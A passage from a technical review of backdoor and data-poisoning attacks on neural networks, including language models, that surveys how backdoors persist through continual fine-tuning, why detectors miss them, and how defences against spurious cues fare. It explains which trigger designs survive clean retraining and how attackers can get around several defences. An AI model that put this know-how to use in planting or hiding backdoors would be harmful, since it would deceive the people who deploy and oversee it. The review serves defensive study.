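In the image classifiers described earlier, most backdoors that entered through data faded over a series of clean updates. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that backdoors with simple triggers also faded in language models, but those with triggers designed to last did not.

The attacker plants a backdoor in the model before releasing it. The model normally judges whether a film review is positive or negative, but refuses to answer when the trigger is present. An unsuspecting user then fine-tunes it on clean reviews, and then on maths and programming tasks with some of the clean reviews mixed in. The table shows how often the trigger worked at each stage.

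| Trigger | Model | At release | After clean reviews | After maths and programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Rare words | LLaMA3.2-1B | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Chosen to work well at release | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Chosen to work well at release | LLaMA3.2-1B | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Chosen to persist | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chosen to persist | LLaMA3.2-1B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

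In the third row, a backdoor that had almost disappeared became more effective again after further clean training, so testing only once is risky. In an even smaller model, with half a billion parameters, the rare-word trigger still worked 70% of the time after training on clean reviews.

Replaying old reviews helped preserve the most persistent backdoor. When Cui and colleagues left them out of the maths and programming stage, the trigger's success rate in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 100% to 67%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 88% to 81%. Freezing part of the network instead preserved both the backdoor and the accuracy on reviews, but the model then did badly at programming.

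This attacker controls the model's training before release and can choose a trigger that suits the model. Someone who contributes ratings or documents has much less control, so the results for rare words are probably a better guide to what they could achieve. All the models were also tiny by current standards.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and the rate depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training that turns a raw model into a commercial chatbot, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

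Unwanted behaviour can also become too rare for a standard test to detect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then gave malicious answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt asked for the Python format, about ten times the rate without that request. Their test consists of eight questions with 100 answers each, so at these rates the model would give about three malicious answers with the request and, on average, fewer than one without it.

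## Telling a planted cue from a real change in the environment

Operators retrain a model so that it learns what is different about a new setting. A planted cue is one of those differences, so a check that rejects everything unfamiliar would reject useful data along with the poisoned data. Suppose the second town mounts its traffic lights sideways and has billboards beside them. Both differences help the model predict the state of the light, but the operator wants it to learn only the sideways mounting.

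### Why the data may not hold the answer

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers, an idea borrowed from robust statistics, where most of the data come from a known kind of distribution and an attacker supplies the rest. Its guarantees depend on knowing something about that distribution, and nobody has a comparable description of the distribution of photographs.

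The argument rests on examples rather than a formal proof. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the original labels. Models trained on the altered dataset were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture from another class. A cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label, so a detector that flags it should also flag an untampered dataset in which some cats happen to wear hats.

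Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can also make an ordinary ImageNet model, trained on data nobody has tampered with, answer "tennis ball". This example is less convincing because the altered picture does contain a tennis ball. A better one comes from earlier work, which found that adding antlers to pictures from other classes makes models trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to answer "deer".

The same pictures of cats in hats could come from an attacker or from an ordinary photographer. The data may not show whether somebody planted the hats, because that depends on how the data was produced. Investigators can test narrower questions, such as whether the model uses a feature and whether that feature predicts the label elsewhere.

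Khaddaj and colleagues also list what existing defences assume. The last column of the table applies each assumption to the traffic-light experiment with billboards at all 37 lights.

| Assumption | Where it fails | Billboards at every light |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the network | The attacker designs the poison to blend in | The new data contain no clean group |
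| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | The attacker uses something like a hat | Billboards are large and ordinary |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | The attacker keeps the labels correct | The images are genuine and also show the lamps |
| Features too common for the attacker to have faked are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features are rare | The pictures are as common as the lamps |

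### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that follows from the attack's success. They define a feature $\phi$ as anything that is either present in an image or absent. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average score for the labelled class, relative to the other classes, on images with the feature when exactly $k$ training images contain it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such image:

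$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A feature is strong if adding one more training image that contains it has a large effect on how the model responds to that feature. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a model recognise that breed considerably, while one more picture with grass in it changes very little. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of images. A model trained without the poisoned images should rarely give the attacker's label to triggered inputs, and a model trained with all of them should do so often, so at some point in between, adding one more poisoned image must have a large effect. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's choice instead.

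To find the strongest feature, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment, each on a random subset of CIFAR-10, usually half. They used these networks to estimate how much including each image in training changes the output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforce one another, removed the 10% of images that appeared most often in such groups, and trained a new model on the rest.

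The method worked well on standard attacks. With false labels on 1.5% of the images, it raised accuracy on triggered images from 19.90% to 85.06%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 86.64% to 85.05%. In a test with correct labels and a poisoning rate of 10%, it raised accuracy on triggered images from 52.08% to 84.66%, compared with 71.93% for the best of four other defences.

The assumption failed in one test with false labels on 5% of the images. Khaddaj and colleagues found that the estimated strength ranked a poisoned image above a clean one only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each network trained on half of the dataset, which contained more poisoned images than the network needed to learn the trigger. Adding one more therefore made no difference, and the trigger's strength was close to zero. When each network trained on 30% of the dataset instead, the ranking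 was correct 99.34% of the time.

A cue in the surroundings would probably make this problem much worse. With billboards at every light, even a small sample of the new data would contain plenty of them, and a sample small enough to avoid the problem might be too small to train a useful network. Removing 10% of the images would leave billboards in all the others. If the sideways lamps were the strongest feature, the method would delete the images the operator most needs.

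The method has a better chance of working when only a few lights have billboards. If three of the 37 lights have them, about 8% of the lights are affected, which is within the range of poisoning rates in the tests. But near-identical video frames from one junction probably reinforce one another with or without a billboard, so the method might flag a junction where nobody planted a cue. It would also take a lot of compute, because thousands of models would have to be trained before every update.

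### What a sequence of datasets can reveal

An operator who retrains repeatedly can compare each new dataset with earlier ones. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, examine when this is enough to protect a model. They study regularization-based continual learning, in which each update fits the newest dataset while a penalty holds the weights near their previous values:

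$$w_t = \arg\min_{w}\Big[\,L_t(w) + \tfrac12\,(w-w_{t-1})^\top H_t\,(w-w_{t-1})\Big]$$

Here $L_t(w)$ is the average loss on dataset $t$, and the matrix $H_t$ determines how strongly the penalty resists changes to different weights. EWC is one such method.

The attacker knows the current model and data, and can alter $K$ of the $T$ datasets. The average squared size of each alteration is at most $M$. Hu and Duan call an attack frequent if $K$ grows in proportion to $T$, and infrequent if $K$ stays below a fixed number. An attack is unbounded if $M$ grows at least in proportion to $T$. It is shifted if the alterations push the data in some direction on average, and non-shifted if they average to zero.

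| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Can the operator guarantee that the model converges to the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, with a check between datasets |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Yes, and faster with a specially chosen $H_t$ |

The proof for the first row needs only one weight. Suppose the correct value is $w^*$, each clean dataset gives that value plus random noise, and the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every dataset. The update then keeps a share $c_t$ of the old weight, between 0 and 1, and takes the rest from the new data. After $T$ updates the model's average error is

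$$\Delta + \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big)\,(w_0 - w^* - \Delta)$$

If the operator lets the model learn, the product shrinks towards zero and the error approaches $\Delta$. If the operator limits weight changes so strictly that the product stays above zero, the model never fully corrects its initial error, even without an attack. For example, let the correct value be 10, the starting weight 0 and the attacker's addition 2. If each update keeps half of the old weight, the weight averages 11.99 after ten updates. The operator's successive datasets all indicate a value of about 12, just as they would if the correct value were 12.

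In the second row, the attacker can use pure noise. Averaging $T$ datasets reduces the variance of independent noise by at most a factor of $T$, so noise whose variance grows in proportion to $T$ never averages out.

### The task-to-task check

When attacks are rare, the operator can look for sudden jumps. The size of the latest update is a poor guide, though, because a large update may be an honest dataset correcting damage from an earlier attack. Hu and Duan therefore combine the last two updates:

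$$d_t = \big\lVert D^1_t\,(w_t-w_{t-1}) - D^2_t\,(w_{t-1}-w_{t-2})\big\rVert$$

They choose the matrices $D^1_t$ and $D^2_t$ so that the influence of the older model $w_{t-2}$ cancels out. With a single weight and a squared loss, the formula simplifies to

$$d_t = |y_t - y_{t-1}|$$

where $y_t$ is the value that dataset $t$ would give on its own. The check thus compares the two newest datasets directly, whatever happened before them. If $d_t$ is well above its recent average, the operator discards both updates and returns to $w_{t-2}$, because the score doesn't show which of the two datasets was poisoned.

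For linear regression, Hu and Duan prove that with a suitable threshold the final error is at most on the order of $K^2/(\varepsilon T)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the accepted chance of a false alarm. If the number of poisoned datasets doubles, the total number of datasets must therefore quadruple to keep the same bound. They also tested the check on photographs divided into 100 tasks, ten of them poisoned. The check detected every attack, both in a pretrained network with a new last layer and in a small network trained from scratch. The pretrained network's accuracy stayed fairly stable under attack, so an operator monitoring only accuracy would have had little warning.

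The theory doesn't cover replay. In the experiments, a replay method called iCaRL did better than EWC against rare shifted attacks, probably because its stored images were clean, but it did worse with frequent noise.

The attacks Hu and Duan tested lower general accuracy, and none of them installs a trigger. A backdoor can leave ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, and they didn't test whether one would cause a visible jump in $d_t$. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker changes only labels, but billboards change the inputs and leave the labels correct.

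The guarantee assumes a single correct rule that never changes, which is its most serious limitation for retraining in a new place. If billboards appear in one dataset and in all later ones, the score may jump once and then return to normal. The operator would discard two updates, but the datasets after that would agree with one another, so the model would learn the cue anyway. Sideways lamps could cause the same jump and the same response, because the check detects a sudden change but can't tell whether someone planted it.

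### Triggers that nobody planted

Ordinary datasets already contain objects that could serve as backdoor triggers. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched ImageNet and Open Images for everyday objects that often appear beside other objects. They built a network that links objects by how many pictures they appear in together. Well-connected objects, such as jeans, chairs and chain-link fences, were candidate triggers. Jeans appear in many pictures of guitars, motorcycles and skateboards.

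These objects became triggers only after the researchers relabelled the pictures that contained them. On Open Images, models trained with the false labels gave the chosen answer for 68% of pictures with the trigger, compared with 0% for models trained without a backdoor. "Natural" in the title therefore describes the pictures, not the false association. An attacker who can change labels would not need to stage or edit any photographs.

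*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a model can have backdoor triggers without being poisoned. The researchers searched 56 downloaded models with ordinary training for fixed changes to the input that reliably produce a wrong answer. They found 315 such triggers, at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused the model to assign 93.82% of ImageNet's test images to a single class. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed a language model's classification of 90% of film reviews.

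Tao and colleagues mainly blame dataset composition, along with network design and training methods. But they found the image triggers by searching for patterns that fool a model. Some of these patterns may not match anything a person would recognise in the training data, so the 315 triggers are not a count of spurious correlations in datasets.

Many of ImageNet's carton photographs have a watermark, which a model can learn as a sign of "carton" even though nobody planned an attack. Anyone who can add the watermark to another picture can then try to exploit that association.

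Finding a trigger does not prove sabotage. The risk to users may be the same whether the cue was planted or accidental, but the operator's response should differ. If it was planted, the operator has reason to distrust everything else from the same source, while an accidental cue mainly calls for more varied data.

### Counting words and labels

Reviewing the labels catches false ones, but it misses a planted cue, such as a billboard or a hat worn by a cat, when the labels are correct. To find such a cue, the operator has to examine which other features appear with each label.

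For text, the defence by He and colleagues does this by counting. For each word $a$ and label $y$, it compares the label's share among the $n$ examples containing the word, $\hat p(y\mid a)$, with its share in the whole dataset, $p(y)$:

$$z = \frac{\hat p(y\mid a) - p(y)}{\sqrt{p(y)\,\big(1-p(y)\big)/n}}$$

If half of all examples have the label and a word appears in $n$ examples, all with that label, the word's score is $\sqrt{n}$. The score is 10 for 100 examples and 100 for 10,000, so common triggers stand out much more than rare ones. He et al. removed every example containing a word with an extreme score, usually one at least 18 standard deviations from the average.

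When the trigger was a few rare words or an inserted sentence, this filter found all the poisoned examples in four datasets. It also removed between 0% and 24.6% of the clean examples. A trigger made from sentence structure was harder to find. In a set of news articles, word counts missed 25.9% of the poisoned examples. Also counting grammatical patterns reduced this to 7.2%, but removed 32.1% of the clean examples. The attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time, because the remaining poisoned examples, about 2% of the training data, were enough to install the backdoor.

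The filter relies on the assumption that harmless words are spread evenly across the labels. Suppose a company launches a faulty kettle and then retrains its complaint detector. The kettle's name will appear almost entirely in complaints, so the filter could delete the messages that the detector needs to learn from. The score works better for flagging suspicious words for a person to examine than for filtering messages automatically.

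Applying it to images would first require a list of things to count. If software listed the objects in each street scene, the billboard pictures and the red and green lamps would all get very high scores.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

Some detectors examine the model instead of the data. Neural Cleanse and TABOR, which missed most of the partly faded backdoors described earlier, look for a class with an unusually small trigger. Both compute an anomaly index that measures how unusual the trigger is, and a value above 2 counts as a warning.

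This approach assumes that the trigger works nearly every time. After some clean updates, the trigger may work on only 40% of images, so the original patch no longer meets the detector's required success rate. The search then has to find a larger change, and the class stops looking unusual. Li and colleagues tried lowering the required rate, but this also made it easier to find small changes that fool a clean model. Clean models had an average index of 2.27 for Neural Cleanse at 50% and 3.31 for TABOR at 25%, so the typical clean model would set off an alarm.

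Detectors often miss backdoors triggered by physical objects, even when the backdoor is newly installed. When Wenger and colleagues used jeans, chairs and similar objects as triggers, Neural Cleanse identified the attacker's target class in only 16% of models. Two other detectors found less than 10% of the poisoned data on average. A fourth, which looks for unusual patterns in the network's internal representations, found 65%, but removing those images and retraining lowered the attack's success by only 4% on average. Scanners also found at most 65 of the 315 triggers that Tao and colleagues found in ordinary models. All these tests predate 2025, and newer detectors may do better.

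### Data from outside the environment

Data from another site can show whether a local correlation also holds there. The operator picks a feature $Z$ and compares $P_e(Y\mid Z)$ at the new site with $P_{e'}(Y\mid Z)$ at the other site. A clear difference marks the feature as a spurious cue, as with the water background in the earlier example.

The same idea could improve the word counts. Suppose "terrible" appears in 200 local reviews and 95% of them are negative, while half of all reviews are negative. Its score is a suspicious 12.7. If 94% of the reviews containing "terrible" elsewhere are also negative, the operator can replace $p(y)$ with 0.94, and the score falls to 0.6. A planted word that isn't linked to the label elsewhere would keep a high score. This suggestion is based on the formula, and He and colleagues didn't test it.

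The comparison gives no result if the feature exists only at the new site, because there is no data for estimating $P_{e'}(Y\mid Z)$. The faulty kettle has no sales history elsewhere, and an attacker can design billboard pictures that appear nowhere else. Ordinary validation images from the first town have the same weakness because they contain no billboards.

A genuine local feature can also fail the comparison. If the second town has a tram signal that no other town uses, the signal will look just as local as the billboards, even though the model should learn it. Someone who knows the town has to tell the two apart, partly by asking who could change each feature and whether changing it would also change what it means.

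The outside data must also come from a source that the attacker doesn't control. In the example with one weight, ten more datasets from the poisoned stream would all indicate a weight of 12. A clean dataset from elsewhere would indicate 10, but the operator would still have to rule out a real difference between the two places.

Tests on outside data can still show that the retrained model reads the lamps less well than the old one did. The decline could be ordinary forgetting or a sign that the new model depends on something local, so it is a reason to investigate further.

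### Changing only the suspected cue

The most direct way to test a suspected cue is to change only that cue, which is the basis of the cue-flip rate described earlier. The operator can take images of a red light, replace the "red" billboard picture with the "green" one, and see whether the model's answer changes. Because the lamp stays the same, a consistent change shows that the model uses the billboard.

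This test works even when the operator doesn't know who put the billboard there and the labels are correct. It also works on a partly faded backdoor, since the operator can count how many answers change instead of requiring nearly all of them to. High word scores, unusual groups of training images or a visit to the site can suggest what to change.

Edited images can mislead, because a model may react to the edges of a pasted picture or to a black square that covers the original. Where possible, the operator should change the real object and take new photographs. The operator should also run the old model on the same altered images as a control, since an unfamiliar billboard might cause errors in a model that never trained on it.

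Testing one cue at a time can also miss cues that point to the same answer. In the worked example for labelled retraining, the core feature had a weight of 1.39 and the cue 2.94. With one cue, reversing it gives a score of $1.39-2.94=-1.55$, which changes the answer and exposes the cue. With two such cues, reversing only one gives $1.39+2.94-2.94=1.39$, and the answer stays correct. It changes only when both are reversed, which gives about $-4.5$. An operator who replaced the billboard pictures but left matching stickers on the lamp posts could therefore wrongly conclude that the model relied on the lamps.

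## Training so that the cue is not relied on

Any remedy needs either examples in which the cue and the label disagree or knowledge from outside the retraining data. Without either, a model that relies on the billboard fits the data as well as one that relies on the lamp, and nothing in training favours using the lamp.

### How many counterexamples it takes

In the log-odds example, the core feature was right on 80% of the new images and the cue on 95%, so the classifier followed the cue whenever the two disagreed. Suppose the operator has 1,000 images with the cue, and the cue agrees with the label on 950 of them. The operator then adds $n$ counterexamples, images in which the cue points to the wrong class. The cue becomes less reliable than the core feature when

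$$\frac{950}{1000+n} < 0.80, \quad\text{which means}\quad n > 187.5$$

With 188 counterexamples, the cue's weight drops from 2.94 to just under 1.39, so the model follows the core feature when the two conflict. This assumes that the counterexamples are split equally between the two classes and that the core feature predicts the correct label for 80% of them too.

188 counterexamples is a bare minimum. The cue still has almost as much weight as the core feature, so it would determine the answer whenever the lamp was a little fainter than usual. Making the cue uninformative takes 900 counterexamples, so that it is right and wrong equally often, 950 times each.

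Photographing more lights that have no billboard doesn't help, because images without the cue leave its weight at 2.94.

An operator who can't collect more counterexamples can give the existing 50 more weight. Counting each one five times lowers the cue's reliability to $950/1200$, or 79%. Several of the methods below do something similar, and differ mainly in how they find the counterexamples. If the cue agrees with the label on all 1,000 images, there are no counterexamples to find.

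Ignoring the cue lowers accuracy while the cue still predicts the label, from 95% to 80% on the original 1,000 images. The drop is smaller if the network can learn to recognize the core feature better, as it could in the traffic-light experiment, where clean retraining reached 98.25% accuracy.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) requires the operator to sort the training data by label and cue. The waterbird photographs, for example, form four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Training then minimizes the average loss in whichever group has the highest:

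$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(y, F_\theta(x))\big]$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. In the worked example, a classifier that follows the cue gets every image right in the group where cue and label agree and every image wrong in the other. One that follows the core feature gets 80% right in both, so Group DRO prefers it.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) found that Group DRO often fails with large networks under standard settings. Such a network can memorize the training examples that don't fit the correlation. The training loss is then almost zero in every group, which leaves Group DRO almost nothing to improve in the worst one. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, with gender as the cue, Group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy in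 the worst group.

Stopping training early prevented the memorization. Group DRO then reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% on the waterbirds and 88.3% on the faces, compared with 60.0% and 41.1% for ordinary training run to completion. Its average accuracy was 0.6 percentage points lower on the waterbirds and 2.8 lower on the faces than that of ordinary training stopped equally early. Combining Group DRO with a strong penalty on large weights also worked. Without Group DRO, the same penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on the waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%, which fits the earlier theory that regularization can increase reliance on a cue.

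Group DRO also works poorly when exceptions are very rare. In a test that Fazla and Hashemi cite, the colour of handwritten digits matched the label on 99.5% of the training images. Group DRO scored 58.7% in the worst group, hardly better than the 56.6% they obtained with ordinary training.

An attacker who knows that an operator uses Group DRO can choose a cue that the operator hasn't labelled. If the groups record the weather and the road type but not the billboards, every group may contain matching billboards, and then the worst-group loss gives no protection. This follows from how Group DRO works; Sagawa and colleagues didn't test it against an attacker.

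### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

A network that follows the background may still have learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training networks on waterbird pictures and then replacing the background of the test pictures with plain grey:

| Training images in which background and bird match | Worst group, normal background | Worst group, grey background |
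|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained on data with no exceptions recognised the birds once the misleading background was removed. Its last layer had given the background too much weight, as in the earlier test with digits and vehicles.

One remedy is deep feature reweighting. The operator trains the whole network as usual, freezes everything except the last layer, and refits that layer on a small held-out set in which every combination of label and cue is equally common. The refitting takes little computation. In figures that Fazla and Hashemi collected, the method's accuracy on the Waterbirds dataset was 92.1% in the worst group and 96.7% on average.

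Retraining only the last layer can't recover a core feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues joined an image of a 0 or 1 to a harder image and made the digit the cue. When the digit always matched the label, the networks had 0% accuracy in the worst group. The researchers could still recover the core feature from the frozen layers with high accuracy when the harder image showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy in the worst group but that the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

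If all of an operator's local data contain matching billboards, the operator has to get the balanced set elsewhere, for example by photographing lights while the billboards show the wrong pictures. A few hundred such images might be enough, since only one layer has to be trained on them. But the operator has to know about the billboards, and an attacker who can contribute to the balanced set can plant a second cue in it.

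### Training again on the first model's mistakes

Just Train Twice looks for the counterexamples without requiring anyone to label the cue. The operator trains a first model with strong regularization, so that it learns mostly easy patterns, and notes which training examples it gets wrong. The operator then repeats those examples many times in the training data for a second model. In the worked example, the first model follows the cue and misclassifies exactly the 50 counterexamples.

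This works fairly well on clean data. Fazla and Hashemi cite waterbird accuracy of 86.0% in the worst group and 93.6% on average. The operator still needs some examples with cue labels to choose the settings.

An attacker who can write false labels can exploit Just Train Twice, because the method repeats examples that the first model gets wrong, and these include mislabelled ones. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) added a trigger and a false label to 1% of the training images. On the waterbird images, Just Train Twice selected 98.5% of the poisoned images for repetition, along with 94.6% of the genuine images in the rarest group. On the face images, the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers stopped the method from repeating poisoned images.

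They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that selecting examples by their loss can't separate mislabelled examples from genuine rare ones. Suppose the first model gives the right label a probability of 0.95 on an easy image and 0.40 on a genuine rare one. If someone flips the easy image's label, the new label has a probability of 0.05. The easy image's loss is then $-\ln 0.05 = 3.0$, compared with $-\ln 0.40 = 0.9$ for the rare image, so the method selects the mislabelled image first.

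Filtering out poisoned examples before training can also remove rare genuine ones. The EPIc defence, which removes training examples that look isolated from the rest, removed most of the rarest genuine images too. On a sample of the faces, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with the defence and 54.8% when the researchers stopped it from removing rare genuine images. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues combined such a defence with Just Train Twice but couldn't get both low attack success and high worst-group accuracy.

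The evidence is much weaker for attacks that leave the labels correct. In the only clean-label attack tested, the success rate rose from 13.3% to 20.0%. Each of the three runs had five target images, so the difference is one image out of 15.

If a billboard always matches the lamp, the method would probably select none of the images that contain it, because the first model gets them right. It would instead repeat images of lights without billboards. That could help the second model learn to use the lamp, but it wouldn't make the model rely less on the billboard in images that have one.

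### Rules that hold across environments

Invariance methods use data from several environments and look for features that have the same relation to the label in all of them, which is the definition of a core feature. Suppose the cue is right 95% of the time in one town and 60% in another, while the core feature is right 80% of the time in both. The core feature's best weight is 1.39 in both towns, but the cue's is 2.94 in the first and 0.41 in the second, so a single rule can be the best one in both towns only if it leaves out the cue.

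An attacker can get around this method in at least two ways. One is to make the cue equally reliable everywhere. The other, which is easier, is to use the cue in only one town. $Z$ is then always 0 in the other town, so the rule $1.39\,C + 2.94\,Z$ is the best one in both towns and the method does not reject it. The disjoint design in the ConCon experiment exposed the same weakness.

The available results are modest. EIIL, a method that infers the environments from the data instead of using recorded ones, scored 77.2% in the worst group of waterbirds, below ordinary training. It did better on the coloured digits, with 72.8% compared with 56.6%. An operator who records where each image came from should have an easier task than EIIL, so these figures may understate how much invariance training can help with retraining at several sites.

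### Choosing a small training set

The most recent of these methods, by Fazla and Hashemi, trains an ordinary model on a carefully chosen tenth of the data. It needs no labels for the cue:

1. A first network learns the cue. After each pass through the data, the method gives more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, which are mostly those where an easy cue matches the label.
2. A second network learns alongside the frozen first one. The loss takes the first network's answers into account, so the second improves mainly by learning what the cue doesn't explain.
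3. Each example gets two scores, its average loss in each network over the course of training. A high first score suggests that the example lacks a helpful cue, and a high second score suggests that its core feature is hard to learn.
4. The method fills the small training set with examples that have a high first score, then uses the second score to choose the rest.

The waterbird collection has 4,795 training images, and in 240 of them the bird and background disagree. A tenth of the collection is about 480 images, so if the selection worked perfectly, half of them would be exceptions. Fazla and Hashemi compared the result with other methods, for most of which they took the figures from earlier publications:

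| Method | Where it needs cue labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, classes balanced | Nowhere | 81.2% | 98.0% |
| Ordinary training, groups balanced | Training and validation | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.1% | 96.7% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.0% | 93.6% |
| EIIL | Nowhere | 77.2% | 96.5% |
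| Fazla and Hashemi's selection | Nowhere | 91.9% | 92.8% |

Of the measures in the table, average accuracy is the closest to the local accuracy that retraining is meant to improve. The new method lowers it by about five percentage points here, but raised it on two of the other three datasets, from 76.0% to 91.8% on the coloured digits and from 83.3% to 86.9% on pictures of cars. Balancing the groups did not lower average accuracy on the waterbirds, so an operator who already knows the cue may not need a more complex method.

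Fazla and Hashemi didn't test poisoned data, and their selection may have the same weakness as Just Train Twice. If an attacker mislabelled 1% of the waterbird images (about 48) and all of them ended up in the set of 480, the poisoned share would rise from 1% to 10%.

### Retraining in sequence

When datasets arrive one after another, the exceptions to one month's cue may appear only in another month's data. Lee and colleagues' method, group-class balanced greedy sampling (BGS), keeps some of these exceptions by storing an equal number of images for each combination of class and cue during the updates. After the last update, the operator freezes all but the last layer of the network and refits that layer on the stored images.

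Lee and colleagues added BGS to several continual learning methods. On the ten tasks of colour and greyscale photographs, adding it to LwF with a memory of 2,000 images lowered the cue-flip rate from 28.0% to 16.8% and raised accuracy from 59.6% to 66.9%. On the faces, adding it to replay with 640 stored images reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 37.5 to 30.5 points, but overall accuracy fell from 81.0% to 80.0%. Adding Group DRO to EWC instead reduced the gap more, from 36.3 to 21.8 points, but lowered accuracy by about five points.

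BGS needs a label for the cue on every stored image, so it would not help with a billboard that nobody had thought to label. The frozen features may also still be biased.

Some operators can't store any old data, for instance because of privacy rules. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who supplies the data for one task and knows nothing about the model or the other tasks. In the "bait" attack, the attacker blurs every image in half of the task's classes and leaves the labels correct, so that blur becomes a cue.

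In one experiment, CIFAR-10 was divided into five tasks of two classes each, and one class in the third task was blurred. With LwF, the blurring reduced final accuracy from 62.3% to 43.8% on the earlier tasks and from 63.9% to 50.2% on the later ones. When a model was trained on all the data together, the same attack barely affected the other tasks. The attack also depended on blurring nearly every image in the affected classes. In a similar test on CIFAR-100, blurring 80% of those images did much less harm than blurring all of them.

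Testing on held-out data from the poisoned task did little to reveal the problem, because that data contained the same blur. Pawlak and colleagues therefore propose saving the model before each update, testing it afterwards and restoring the saved version if the test suggests poisoning. The test measures how much the network's average internal signals have changed, adds up the change layer by layer, and compares how this total grows with how it grew for an early task that the operator trusts.

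With the simplest threshold, the test caught 80% of attacks that blurred every class and 60% of bait attacks. In the bait tests, it also raised a false alarm on 2.2% of clean tasks. If 8% of tasks were poisoned with bait, about three alarms in ten would be false. The operator loses the whole update with each alarm, which in the traffic-light experiment would mean returning to 65.51% accuracy in the second town. A real change, such as sideways lamps, might also shift the internal signals. The detectors described earlier have the same problem.

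An attacker who knows about the test can use a weaker blur, which does less damage but is probably harder to detect. These attacks reduce accuracy, and the researchers didn't test whether the defence would detect a trigger that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged.

Stored clean images protected the earlier tasks but not the poisoned one. With a memory of 2,000 images and plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the earlier tasks was 73.8% after a bait attack and 73.9% without one. On the poisoned task, accuracy immediately after training was 49.0%, compared with 97.6% on clean data. The stored images came from earlier tasks, so the model could not learn from them what the blurred class looks like without the blur.

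### Measures during data collection

Operators can also make a cue less reliable before training begins. Collecting data at several sites helps if a cue from one site appears at another without the matching label. The ConCon experiment supports this for joint training on synthetic images, but it involved no attacker. Spreading collection over several months is supported only by reasoning. It would force an attacker to keep the billboards synchronized for longer, and some ordinary cues, such as snow or a temporary sign, would disappear in that time.

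Masking removes the surroundings, so the model can't learn from them. An operator could crop each image tightly around the lamp, which would exclude most billboards but not a sticker on the lamp post. The operator has to crop images the same way in use as in training. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only on images of birds with grey backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy was 95.5% on grey backgrounds but 75.2% on normal ones.

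Xiao and colleagues tested a method that alters images only during fine-tuning. It uses the model being fine-tuned to estimate which patches of an image matter most for the label, masks either those patches or the rest, and fills the gaps with pieces of other images. The fine-tuned model then has to produce internal features close to those of the original pretrained model on the altered image:

$$L = L_{\text{label}}(x,y) + \beta\,\lVert \hat f(x') - f(x')\rVert^2$$

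Here $x'$ is the altered image, $\hat f$ and $f$ give the features of the original and fine-tuned models, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term. The original model supplies knowledge from outside the data, so the method doesn't need counterexamples. In the reported experiments, the method balanced accuracy on the new data and on other image collections better than earlier methods did, and masking the main object was generally the most robust choice.

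They didn't test planted cues. If the model already relies on the billboard, the method may treat the billboard as the main object. The original model's features probably represent billboards too, and a last layer trained on the new labels could still use them.

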